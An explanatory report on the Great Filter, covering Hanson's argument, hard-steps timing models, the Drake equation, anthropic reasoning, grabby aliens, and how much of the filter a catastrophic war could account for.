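# The Great Filter, Great-Power Rivalry and Advanced Technology: How Likely Is a Catastrophic War?

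## What is the Great Filter, and where does war come into it?

The Great Filter is the total improbability of dead matter giving rise to a civilisation that expands lastingly through space. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) introduced the term in *The Great Filter*. He starts from the observation that space looks dead, and asks how much of that improbability life on Earth has already got past (the past filter) and how much is still to come (the future filter). War matters to the future filter because, if something regularly destroys civilisations at about humanity's stage, one candidate is a war fought with nuclear weapons or whatever comes after them.

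Nobody has found any visible sign of another civilisation, an observation known as the Great Silence. Many writers call it the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) separates the two, since Fermi was talking about alien visits to Earth and the Great Silence concerns the rest of the Galaxy, but for Hanson's purposes they are much the same.

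Searches have still found no confirmed alien signals. Universe Today's *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard* describes how a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent a decade using the Green Bank radio telescope to listen to more than 70,000 stars for the narrow-band signals that only technology should produce. Their software flagged 100 million candidates, all of which came from human equipment such as phones and satellites. The team concluded, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has a transmitter strong enough for their search to pick up. Starr (2026) reports in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* that, as of September 2026, there were still no concrete signs of life of any kind beyond Earth.

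A radio search is weaker evidence than those numbers make it seem, because the Galaxy has around 100 billion stars and a civilisation may not broadcast. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on radio searches, since it rests on the absence of something much easier to detect.

### From crowded niches to an empty sky

Living things on Earth have kept spreading to wherever they could reach and survive. Hanson takes this as the first premise and adds that a few individuals are enough to settle a new niche, even if the rest of their kind stay put. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples in Europe eventually explored instead. The same should hold for humanity's descendants once they can travel between the stars. Even if most prefer to stay home, some will go as long as their society leaves room for dissenters.

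The second premise is that they will be able to. Hanson thought that small, fast, self-reproducing machines capable of crossing interstellar space looked possible within a few centuries. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) estimates that if such probes travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and built copies of themselves wherever they landed, they could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of light speed, it might take twenty million. Both periods are far shorter than the billions of years that evolution took on Earth.

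Hanson uses these premises to make a deliberately modest estimate that our descendants have a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching an "explosive" point within a million years. After that point, they would spread outwards at close to the speed of light, and no single disaster could stop them. We would be able to see such an expansion, because colonists would put collectors around stars, take asteroids and planets apart for material, and perhaps rebuild whole galaxies. Yet Jupiter is intact, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies very well with physics alone. So it seems that nobody in the part of the universe we can see has reached the explosive point.

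This is puzzling because biologists have plausible accounts of how each stage of life arose, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how we could reach the stars. If all those accounts were right, some other civilization should have reached the stars already. At least one step must therefore be far less likely than it looks.

One possible explanation for why no civilisation has colonised Earth is that expansion is slow. In *Galactic Civilizations*, the astronomers Newman and Sagan (1978) modelled colonisation as a kind of diffusion, using the mathematics ecologists apply to animals dispersing over a landscape. In their model, the inner worlds of an empire fill up and have nothing to spare for new ships, so settlers come only from the frontier. The frontier then advances more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft, and the nearest civilisation would have to last more than 30 million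 years to have reached Earth by now. With strictly zero population growth, the figure rises to 13 billion years, about the age of the universe. They concluded that Earth is uncolonised because there are too many worlds to settle, and that spacefaring societies need not be rare.

It is a serious model, but 30 million years is short compared with a planet's history. The model explains the silence only if colonising civilisations usually die or lose interest within that time. Newman and Sagan thought very old civilisations would have quite different motives. Hanson expects the reverse, since colonists who travel slowly or linger too long will be outnumbered by those who don't.

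### Nine steps, and why easy ones are bad news

Hanson sets out a best guess at the path from dead matter to visible expansion, and says that the list is not complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic material
2. something that reproduces itself, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. life with many cells
7. animals with big brains that use tools
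8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonies through space

The first eight entries belong to the past filter, and whatever lies between the eighth and the ninth is the future filter. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) describes the original argument as pointing to a single barrier, with several improbable steps as an extension. But the original essay allows for "one or more" improbable steps from the start, and its arithmetic spreads the improbability over eleven steps.

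The silence fixes roughly how large the whole filter must be, so the easier the steps behind us were, the more of the filter lies ahead. Suppose that only one star in 10^22 produces an expanding civilisation. If one star in 10^20 gets as far as we have, then a civilisation at our stage has a one in a hundred chance of going on to expand. If biologists showed that the earlier steps are easy, and that one star in a million gets this far, that chance would drop to one in 10^16.

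This is why Bostrom hopes that space probes will find nothing alive on Mars. If life had started there independently, the origin of life would not be a great obstacle, which would rule out one of the best candidates for a filter in our past. A more complex organism would rule out more steps, and a fossil of something like a vertebrate would be the worst find of all. Hanson draws the same conclusion about radio signals from another civilisation, which would show that getting as far as radio is not so hard and would be worse news if they came from nearby.

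### Working the sum

The argument requires a filter strong enough that the number of stars, multiplied by the chance that any one of them produces an expanding civilisation, is not much more than one. Hanson puts the number of stars in our past universe at a billion trillion (10^21), and his technical appendix uses a chance of about 10^-22 per star. Bostrom multiplies 100 billion stars per galaxy by 100 billion galaxies to get 10^22 stars. The tenfold difference between their star counts hardly matters here.

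Hanson gets there with eleven steps. These are not the nine in the list with two more added. About nine are hard steps in biology, meaning evolutionary steps whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable; he infers their number from the spacing of major innovations in the fossil record. The tenth is getting the right sort of planet around the right sort of star. The eleventh is that humanity either succeeds or destroys itself soon. If each step lets through one case in a hundred, the chance of passing all eleven is

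(1/100)^11 = 10^-22,

which is about what is needed. For a biological step, one in a hundred corresponds to an expected wait of around thirty billion years, a hundred times the 0.3 billion years or so that he takes as typical for such a step on Earth.

The one in a hundred is a logarithmic average over the steps, not a forecast that humanity has a 99% chance of destroying itself. Hanson says the filter need not be spread evenly. If there is no future danger, the eleventh step drops out, and the other ten give the same total if each lets through about one case in 160 on average instead of one in 100. We cannot tell from the silence alone which of these is right.

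The size of the number does rule out some explanations, however. If only one planet per galaxy ever passed a given step, 100 billion planets would still pass it across 100 billion galaxies, so the step would account for only half of the 22 powers of ten. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* also disputes that the biological steps were hard in the required sense.

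### What Hanson says about war

Hanson considers massive nuclear war and ecological disaster the most pessimistic of the social explanations. To act as the filter, he argues, war would probably have to come before a civilisation has dispersed across its solar system, because after that even a devastating war would leave survivors elsewhere, unless it could destroy the sun. He thinks it possible, "though unlikely", that only one world in a million at our stage avoids such a fate.

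The figure covers war and ecological collapse together, and it describes an extreme case, not his estimate of the danger. If it were right, 999,999 out of every million civilisations like ours would destroy themselves. Even then, as he notes, most of the filter would remain unexplained, because one in a million accounts for only six powers of ten out of the 22 required in the sum above.

He thinks most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he believes we understand least. He also says social scientists have good reasons to expect that competitive populations will tend to avoid wars with severe consequences. The essay offers no history of wars to support this brief remark, and a general tendency to avoid ruinous wars is compatible with an occasional failure. But the argument doesn't have to be very strong to counter the claim that war destroys nearly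 everyone, because a modest share of civilisations that keep the peace long enough to spread out would be enough to fill the sky.

Other writers have given war a larger part. Nuclear self-destruction was a standard explanation of the silence during the Cold War, according to *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), and the list of technologies that might destroy a civilisation has grown since. Carl Sagan, the best-known of these writers, argued in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that some civilisations set limits on what they may do with their powers and pass safely through a "time of perils", while others perish. But if some survive, their descendants should be visible, so war alone does not explain the silence.

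According to Hanson, Sagan and William Newman argued in an earlier paper, from 1983, that a civilisation either destroys itself with nuclear weapons or learns to live with other groups "in mutual respect", losing its territoriality and aggression in the process. No civilisation would then reach us, because the aggressive ones destroy themselves and the survivors no longer want an empire. This goes further than their 1978 paper, in which they only raised the possibility that warfare is an illness that civilisations outgrow in their first hundred thousand years or so.

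Hanson raises a strong objection to this argument. The choice between ruin and pacifism could explain a substantial part of the filter only if situations like ours led to it very reliably, and Sagan and Newman give no reason to expect that. Hanson knows of no correlation between a taste for fighting and a taste for settling new places, beyond the fact that temporarily powerful groups do more of both. And if some crisis did eliminate the urge to expand, selection would eventually bring it back wherever variation survived. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) adds that the nuclear standoff of the Cold War may not have been inevitable even in human history, much less in alien societies, which casts doubt on the ruin half of the choice.

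### Two questions about war

So far this section has considered war only as an explanation for why we see no other civilizations. To explain that, war would have to stop nearly all of them. A much smaller danger would still matter a great deal to people on Earth. To compare these two levels of danger, we need to define a few terms.

A great power is a state with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against its strongest rivals. The United States and China are the obvious current examples. In this report, a catastrophic war is one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A war could easily be catastrophic without being existential, and only an existential war can act as a filter. The hazard rate is the chance that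 an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

Assuming a constant hazard rate, the table shows how high the yearly chance of a war that permanently ends a civilisation's prospects would have to be for war to act as a filter. It covers two lengths of time before the civilisation spreads beyond its home planet.

| Civilisations that get through | Yearly chance, over 100 years | Yearly chance, over 1,000 years |
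|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5% | 0.46% |
| 1 in a million | 13% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10^22 (the whole filter) | 40% | 4.9% |

The longer a civilisation stays on one planet, the lower the yearly risk needed to destroy it, so it matters a lot when it spreads beyond that planet. But to explain the Great Filter, practically every civilisation would have to face a risk that high, whatever its politics.

Whether war could be the Great Filter is thus a separate question from whether great-power rivalry and new technology make a catastrophic war likely on Earth in the coming decades. The evidence on the second question comes from the record of past wars, the weapons that states hold and their reasons to use them. The answers can differ enormously. Suppose the chance of a war that ends humanity's prospects is 0.1% a year. Over a century the chance would be nearly 10%, which would make such a war one of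 the gravest dangers humanity faces. But if every civilisation faced the same risk for a century, about nine in ten would survive it, and war would account for about one five-hundredth of the 22 powers of ten.

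## Does the silence of space show that the danger lies ahead of us?

The silence is bad news for humanity only if the steps behind us were fairly easy. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that they were extremely hard. His argument relies on only two lengths of time from our own solar system, so it requires no information about other planets.

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the Sun will shine for about 10 billion years in all. These periods differ only by a factor of about two, though one depends on the pace of evolution and the other on nuclear physics. Carter thought it unlikely that evolution usually takes about as long as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. The remaining possibility is that it usually takes far longer than a star like the Sun allows. Most planets would then never produce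 intelligent life, and the few that did would mostly do so rather late, as Earth did.

### Five locks in one hour

Carter attributed the slowness to a small number of hard steps. Hanson shows how such steps behave by imagining someone who has one hour to pick five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes ten times as long to pick as the one before. The person opens all five within the hour in about one attempt in ten thousand. The table shows what happens in those successful attempts.

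| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In successful attempts, the easy locks take about their usual time, while the four-dial and five-dial locks each take about a quarter of an hour, even though the five-dial lock is ten times harder. The hour allowed is so short compared with the 10 or 100 hours they usually take that each is about equally likely to open at any moment within it. Making a hard lock harder therefore makes success rarer but has almost no effect on when the lock opens in a successful attempt.

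More generally, when n hard steps all happen within a window of length T, their times are distributed like n points chosen uniformly at random from that window. They divide it into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1). The chance that all n steps happen within the window is proportional to T^n.

We can learn almost nothing about how hard a step was from the time it took on Earth, but the time left after the last step hints at how many hard steps there were. Carter at first assumed that life on Earth would last as long as the Sun, which allowed for only one or two. Later climate models cut the remaining time for complex life to about a billion years, out of a window of roughly 5.5 billion, which suggests four or five. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) presents Carter's own revised count. Other researchers have found that any number up to twelve is compatible with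 the timing.

Hanson also checked the gaps between steps against the fossil record. The first simple cells appeared within 0.9 billion years of Earth's cooling, and large complex cells about 2 billion years after the earliest signs of life. Evolution sped up 0.8 billion years later, perhaps because of sexual reproduction. Animals and plants with many cells followed after another 0.5 billion years, and humans 0.6 billion years after that. The gaps are uneven, but random gaps would be too, so the fossils fit the model. This is a weak test, because many other spacings would also have fit.

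### What the dates can tell us

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) quantified Carter's argument in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They estimated how long each of four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) should be expected to take, given when it happened on Earth. To reflect near-total ignorance, they started by assuming that the expected time for each transition could be anything from about five minutes to 10^19 years, with every power of ten equally likely.

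They then updated on the dates of the four transitions, correcting for the fact that nobody would be here to study them unless all four had happened in time. (This selection effect is called anthropic shadow when it hides past disasters from us.) Very short expected times fit the dates poorly, since a step that normally takes a million years should not have taken a billion. Very long ones fit well, and once the expected time is well beyond Earth's lifetime, making it a million times longer does not change the fit, for the same reason that the four-dial and five-dial locks look alike.

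The version with all four transitions gave a 99.97% probability that a planet like Earth has less than a 1% chance of completing them in time, and an 89% probability that the chance is below one in 10^24. If the chance is that low, we would probably be the only intelligent species in the observable universe.

Even before Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked at any dates, their assumptions gave an 82% probability that life like ours had a less than 1% chance of arising, and a 29% probability that the chance was below one in 10^24. The dates shifted the answer a good deal, but the extreme odds are possible only because the starting range for expected transition times extended to 10^19 years. With three transitions, they would have to rule out expected times above about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability to life like ours having a better than one in ten chance. They consider such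 a limit unreasonable given how little anyone knows about the origin of life, which seems right. Still, the size of the past filter depends on whether the steps were hard or extremely hard, and the fossil dates can only show that they were not quick.

### Or was the planet just not ready?

Carter said it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Daniel Mills and three colleagues give a geological reason in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained practically no oxygen, and oxygen reached something like today's level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. Complex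 cells and animals needed oxygen too, though much less of it. On this view, each step happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and there may have been no hard steps at all.

However, some of these steps seem to have happened only once in four billion years, as one would expect if they were improbable. Mills and his colleagues offer several other explanations. The evidence for other origins may have vanished. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora*, for example, acquired its own photosynthetic machinery from bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three species of this kind are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them. Alternatively, the first lineage to make a step may have filled the niche and left no room for a second. Life may even have destroyed the conditions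 for its own origin, since the oxygen from photosynthesis ended the chemistry in which life began.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated the point about oxygen and ran a version of their model in which the last steps could not begin until oxygen levels were high enough. The steps then looked faster, but more than 60% of the probability stayed on odds worse than one in 10^12. This is a weaker rebuttal than it sounds, because the result again depends heavily on the wide starting range. Mills and his colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen could itself have been luck, which would still leave a hard step, but a geological one.

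Astronomers may be able to settle this by finding out how many Earth-like planets have oxygen in their atmospheres. Very few should if the origin of life or of photosynthesis was hard, but oxygen should be common on planets that are old enough if Mills and his colleagues are right. Biologists continue to propose bottlenecks. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two steps Carter first suggested.

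### Is the silence even surprising?

Some astronomers think there is nothing to explain yet because the search has barely begun. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report this objection in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, but it applies to radio signals, not to the visible colonies that Hanson's argument is about. There is a more interesting reason not to be surprised, even if the sky is empty.

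It concerns the Drake equation, a rough way of estimating the number N of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. fl is the fraction of those planets that develop life, fi is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years for which they stay detectable. People usually make one best guess for each term and multiply the guesses together. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this habit creates the paradox.

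"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how single best guesses can make an empty galaxy seem far too unlikely. Suppose that the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the chance one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the probability of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time, even though the average number of civilisations is still 100. This happens because the product becomes tiny when a few of the factors are fairly small at once.

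Sandberg and colleagues applied this to the real equation in two ways. First, they mixed and matched other scientists' published values for each factor. Although most published totals are optimistic, these combinations gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

They then drew up their own ranges. Most span between one and three powers of ten, but L runs from 100 years to 10 billion. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, because nobody knows how much of a young planet's surface had suitable chemistry, and the chance of the right molecules coming together by luck falls exponentially with their size. With these ranges, the chance that we are alone rises to 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The average number of civilisations in the Galaxy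 is still 27 million, because it includes a minority of possibilities in which the Galaxy is very crowded.

After taking account of the silence, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" raises its estimate of the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe to between 39% and 85%. The low figures come from finding no signals among 1,000 nearby stars, and the high ones from the observation that nobody seems to have settled our part of the Galaxy.

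In the same calculation, accounting for the silence lowered the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of 7 to 10^37, depending on the evidence used. It lowered the median for L by a factor of two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence should mainly make us think life is rare, and that it gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival.

One possible objection is that the result depends almost entirely on the enormous range Sandberg and colleagues use for the origin of life. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, they find a 41% chance that the Galaxy is otherwise empty. But they put the middle of that range at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and raising it by a factor of ten billion makes little difference. Avoiding the conclusion would require knowledge that nobody has, namely that life can't be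 extremely rare. They also treat the factors as independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel have shown that strong correlations between the factors could affect Great Filter arguments, though the effect was modest in the cases that Sandberg and colleagues tested.

The paper makes a strong case that the silence is unsurprising, but a weaker one that it has nothing to do with our future. When we learn that a product of several numbers is small, we should mostly lower our estimate of whichever number we were least sure of. The paper let its estimate for the origin of life vary over some 200 powers of ten and its estimate for the lifetime of civilisations over only eight, so nearly all of the revision was bound to fall on the origin of life. It acknowledges that the answer could change if the uncertainty about the past shrank to less than seven powers of ten, or if the chance of becoming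 detectable turned out to be radically uncertain. Someone who takes seriously the idea that a certain technology destroys every civilisation that discovers it would want a much wider range for the future than the paper used.

### Grace's three worlds

Both calculations leave out a further piece of evidence, our own existence. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* accepts that the silence alone can't be strong evidence of a filter ahead, for the reasons just given. It addresses Katja Grace's argument that our existence makes the evidence overwhelming.

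The argument depends on the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from the fact that one exists. Under this rule, we favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like us would exist if they were true. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if heads. If you know only this and that you are one of the people created, the self-indication assumption makes heads twice as likely as tails. Many people think heads and tails should remain equally likely.

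*Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) applies this rule to Hanson's puzzle. A simplified version has three planets and three stages of life, and we are at the middle stage. The filter stops two of the planets, and the other always reaches the last stage. The filter could be in any of three places, which we initially assume are equally likely.

| Where the filter is | Planets reaching stage 1 | Planets reaching stage 2 (ours) | Planets reaching stage 3 | Total |
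|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Knowing only that we exist, we weight the three worlds by their total populations, which gives 3:5:7. We also know that we are at stage 2, as are one in three inhabited places in the top row, one in five in the middle row and three in seven in the bottom row. Multiplying each weight by its fraction gives 1:1:3, so the chance that the filter is still ahead of us rises from one third to three fifths.

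With only three planets the shift is mild. In a real galaxy, a world in which the filter lies ahead could contain billions of civilisations at our stage for every one in a world where the filter lies behind. The 3 in the ratio would then be in the billions, and we could be almost certain of failing to spread through space. Sandberg and colleagues' reassuring conclusion would also fail, since the self-indication assumption gives hardly any weight to the possibility that life is extremely rare. According to a comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, the assumption favours life being about as common as it can be without making the silence too surprising.

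### Should we accept the assumption?

Supporters of the self-indication assumption like that it cancels the Doomsday Argument, which says we should not expect vastly more humans to live after us than have lived before, because we would then be improbably early in the line. The assumption favours a large total number of people by just enough to offset this. Yet it is also used to argue for a different doomsday, in which the Great Filter lies ahead of us.

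However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the assumption practically guarantees, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite. It would also be hard to refute someone who claimed that each planet has 10^10^100 copies on "other planes", because the number of observers would outweigh the implausibility of the claim. They concede that their own result fails under the assumption, as would any scientific finding that implied fewer observers. These consequences are a serious reason to distrust the assumption, though philosophers have not found an alternative without strange consequences of its own.

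The main rival to self-indication is the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class. Each world is then weighted by the share of those observers who are in our position, however many observers it has. In Grace's example, if the reference class includes all three stages, the three worlds get weights of 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7. The chance that the filter lies ahead is then about 45%, compared with 60% under self-indication. If the class includes only observers at stage 2, everyone in it is in our position in every world, and the chance stays at one third.

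The choice of reference class matters a lot, and nobody has a good rule for making it. *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of the thesis, explains that under self-sampling we should expect larger filters between our own stage and later stages that fall within the class. If the class includes the inhabitants of a future galactic empire, who would vastly outnumber us, this becomes the Doomsday Argument and the effect is huge, but there may be no effect if the class excludes them.

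Grace takes some comfort that the rival principles mostly imply we should be more worried, so we don't have to decide between them to reach that conclusion. But they differ on how much more worried we should be. One can turn a small worry into near-certainty, while another may leave the estimate unchanged.

The reply about simulations starts from the self-indication assumption but argues against Grace's conclusion. A civilisation that spread across galaxies could run huge numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. If so, the worlds with the most observers like us are ones where some civilisation survived, and the self-indication assumption makes those worlds more probable. In a comment on *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, one modeller reports that the assumption no longer implies doom once the model includes such simulations. But then we are probably simulated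 ourselves. People who find this absurd may take it as further evidence against the self-indication assumption, and Grace's argument is much weaker either way.

### What life on Mars would change

Reason's *No ETs Is Good News for Humanity's Future* gives the intuition behind Bostrom's hope that Mars is dead: if life started twice around one star, it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy. In Sandberg and colleagues' calculation, an empty universe is unsurprising because life may hardly ever start. Finding that life had started independently on Mars would rule out that possibility, and with it most of their explanation.

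Rocks from Mars have landed on Earth, so microbes could have travelled between the planets. If microbes on both were related, they would be evidence of only one origin of life, not two independent ones.

Even if life arose independently on Mars, that would not show that the whole filter lies ahead of us, since complex cells and intelligence could still be very hard to evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a case with just two transitions, the origin of life and complex cells, in which life could have started almost at once. They still found only a 16% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1% chance of completing both. Martian bacteria would therefore be bad news, but not decisive evidence that the danger lies ahead. A sterile Mars would be very weak good news, because we would expect one dead neighbour whether life starts on one planet in a thousand or one in 10^30.

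### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that expanding civilisations may already hold 40% to 50% of the universe, so the silence may not mean that nobody is expanding anywhere.

They start by asking why we are here so early, which is another puzzle about timing. Small stars last far longer than the Sun, some for trillions of years. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T is proportional to T^n, so if there are six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times the chance. Nearly all intelligent life should then appear in the distant future, around small stars.

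Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that planets around small stars must be more than 10,000 times worse for life. Hanson and colleagues instead suggest that we are early because there will be no room for civilisations like ours to arise later. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it takes and prevents newcomers like us from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must have appeared before then.

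The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps is estimated from Earth's history, and Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear is estimated from today's date, on the assumption that we are a typical example of a civilisation that might become one. Their speed is inferred from the fact that we can't see any. If they expanded slowly, we would see their regions as huge patches in the sky. If they expand at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive not long after their light does, and they have already occupied most places from which they could be seen. Hanson and colleagues estimate from these values that our descendants would meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

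This changes what we can infer from the silence about our own future. Let R be the number of quiet civilisations for each one that becomes grabby, so that a civilisation like ours has a one in R chance of doing so. For us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, R would have to be over 10,000. For us to expect one to be active there now, R would have to be over ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years each. In a Twitter poll on humanity's chances, the median answer amounted to an R of about 2.5. With an R like that we should expect to hear nothing from our own galaxy, so its silence is compatible with excellent prospects for us. A signal from a neighbour would suggest that R is very large and our prospects are terrible.

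A large R need not mean that civilisations die, since they could also choose to stay at home or be unable to leave. Hanson and colleagues note that the self-indication assumption weights each value of R in proportion to its size and so favours large values, which is the same argument Grace makes.

The model has obvious weak points. If Mills and his colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the puzzle about our earliness mostly disappears, and so does the need for a deadline. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) avoids this problem with a simpler model, which uses only the rate at which galaxies produce some self-spreading technology, the speed at which it spreads, and the date when it first becomes possible. At a tenth of the speed of light, such a technology would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever produced it. Near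 the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. So the basic conclusion that very few expanding civilisations would be enough to fill the sky doesn't depend on hard steps.

Kipping also considers the self-indication assumption, which would favour a universe that is about 63% full, a much less gloomy answer than Grace's. The answers differ because Kipping assumes that the number of civilisations rises and falls with the number that expand. If the fraction that expand can vary, the same reasoning favours universes with very many civilisations, hardly any of which expand, as Grace found.

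*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. Machines might spread without harvesting the light of whole galaxies. Hanson and colleagues allow for something similar, and suggest that astronomers look for the faint circular borders of alien regions. If expansion can be quiet, an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence that nobody gets past our stage, though we would still need to explain why nobody has taken over our own solar system.

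### How far to move the estimate

We can calculate how much the silence should raise our estimate of the danger ahead without using any special rule about observers. Suppose we start with a 1% probability that practically every civilisation at our stage fails to spread, and a 99% probability that a decent share succeed. If practically all fail, the sky is certain to be empty. If a decent share succeed, it is empty only if there was nobody else to begin with, which has a 38% chance under Sandberg and colleagues' ranges. The silence is then about 2.6 times as likely if practically all fail, so our 1% rises to 2.6%. Under their more optimistic mixture of published estimates, which gives only a 10% chance that we are alone, it rises to about 9%.

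These figures are rough. The Drake equation counts civilisations that are detectable at one time, but an expanding civilisation leaves permanent traces, so the 38% is probably a little too high. The grabby-aliens model works in the other direction. If civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, anyone in our position would probably see an empty sky even if many such civilisations exist, and the silence would hardly change the estimate.

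Most civilisations would survive more ordinary levels of danger, so the sky would look the same with or without them. We therefore can't use the silence to tell whether the risk of a ruinous war this century is 1% or 20%, even though the difference matters enormously to us.

Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption and rejects the reply about simulations should be far more pessimistic than the 2.6% suggests. It is not obvious how to act on an argument one only partly believes, but someone who gives Grace's argument a one in ten chance of being right might reasonably end up at around 12%. That would be the probability that practically nobody spreads through space, whatever the reason. The reason could be that the journey is too difficult, so only part of the 12% would be a probability of catastrophe, and a smaller part a probability of war.

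## Which future catastrophes could be a Great Filter?

A future catastrophe has to meet four conditions to account for much of the Great Filter. It must stop nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage, whatever its biology or politics. It must happen before the civilisation spreads beyond its home planet. It must prevent recovery for as long as the planet stays habitable. And it must leave no successor that spreads instead.

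Most familiar disasters fail the first condition. Bostrom rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes because some civilisations would escape them by luck, and he thinks a technology that every civilisation discovers is a more likely filter. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Don’t fear the Filter*, applies the same reasoning to self-inflicted harm. He says global warming might destroy 100 million out of every billion civilisations, or even 900 million, but he sees no way for it to destroy 999,999,999. Some would reach space before ruining their planets, and we would see their descendants. He thinks nuclear war fails the condition for the same reason.

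### How much of the filter could war supply?

If a fraction s of civilisations survives a danger, that danger accounts for −log10(s) of the 22 powers of ten in Hanson's sum. The table shows this calculation for war. Its last column is based on a hypothetical billion civilisations in the visible universe that have reached our stage.

| Civilisations that war ends | Powers of ten supplied (out of 22) | Civilisations left to expand |
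|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3 | 500 million |
| 9 in 10 | 1 | 100 million |
| 99 in 100 | 2 | 10 million |
| All but one in a million | 6 | 1,000 |
| All but one in a billion | 9 | 1 |

A war that ends half of all civilisations would mean even odds of doom for us, yet it supplies only a factor of two.

War could still help explain why we see no other civilisations if very few ever reach our stage. If only ten had reached it and war ended nine in ten, about one would be left, and an empty sky would be no surprise. The rarity of life would then account for a factor of about 10²¹ in the filter, and war for the remaining factor of ten. So our own chances could be poor even if nearly all of the filter lies behind us.

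Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Great Filter isn't magic either*, asks how new research on nuclear war should affect our suspicion that it is the filter. He supposes that the overall risk is 10% and imagines two new papers. One finds that earlier estimates left out key facts, and lowers the figure to 5%. The other uses a huge model and plenty of data, and raises it to 20%. Armstrong argues that the first paper should make us more suspicious and the second less. All of these figures are far below the 99.99% or more that a filter requires, but the first paper shows that the estimates are unreliable, so the true risk could still be far from all of them. He therefore thinks we should look for the filter among risks that nobody can estimate well, such as biotechnology, rather than well-understood ones such as asteroids. That seems right, although ignorance about a risk only makes an extreme value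 possible and is not evidence for one.

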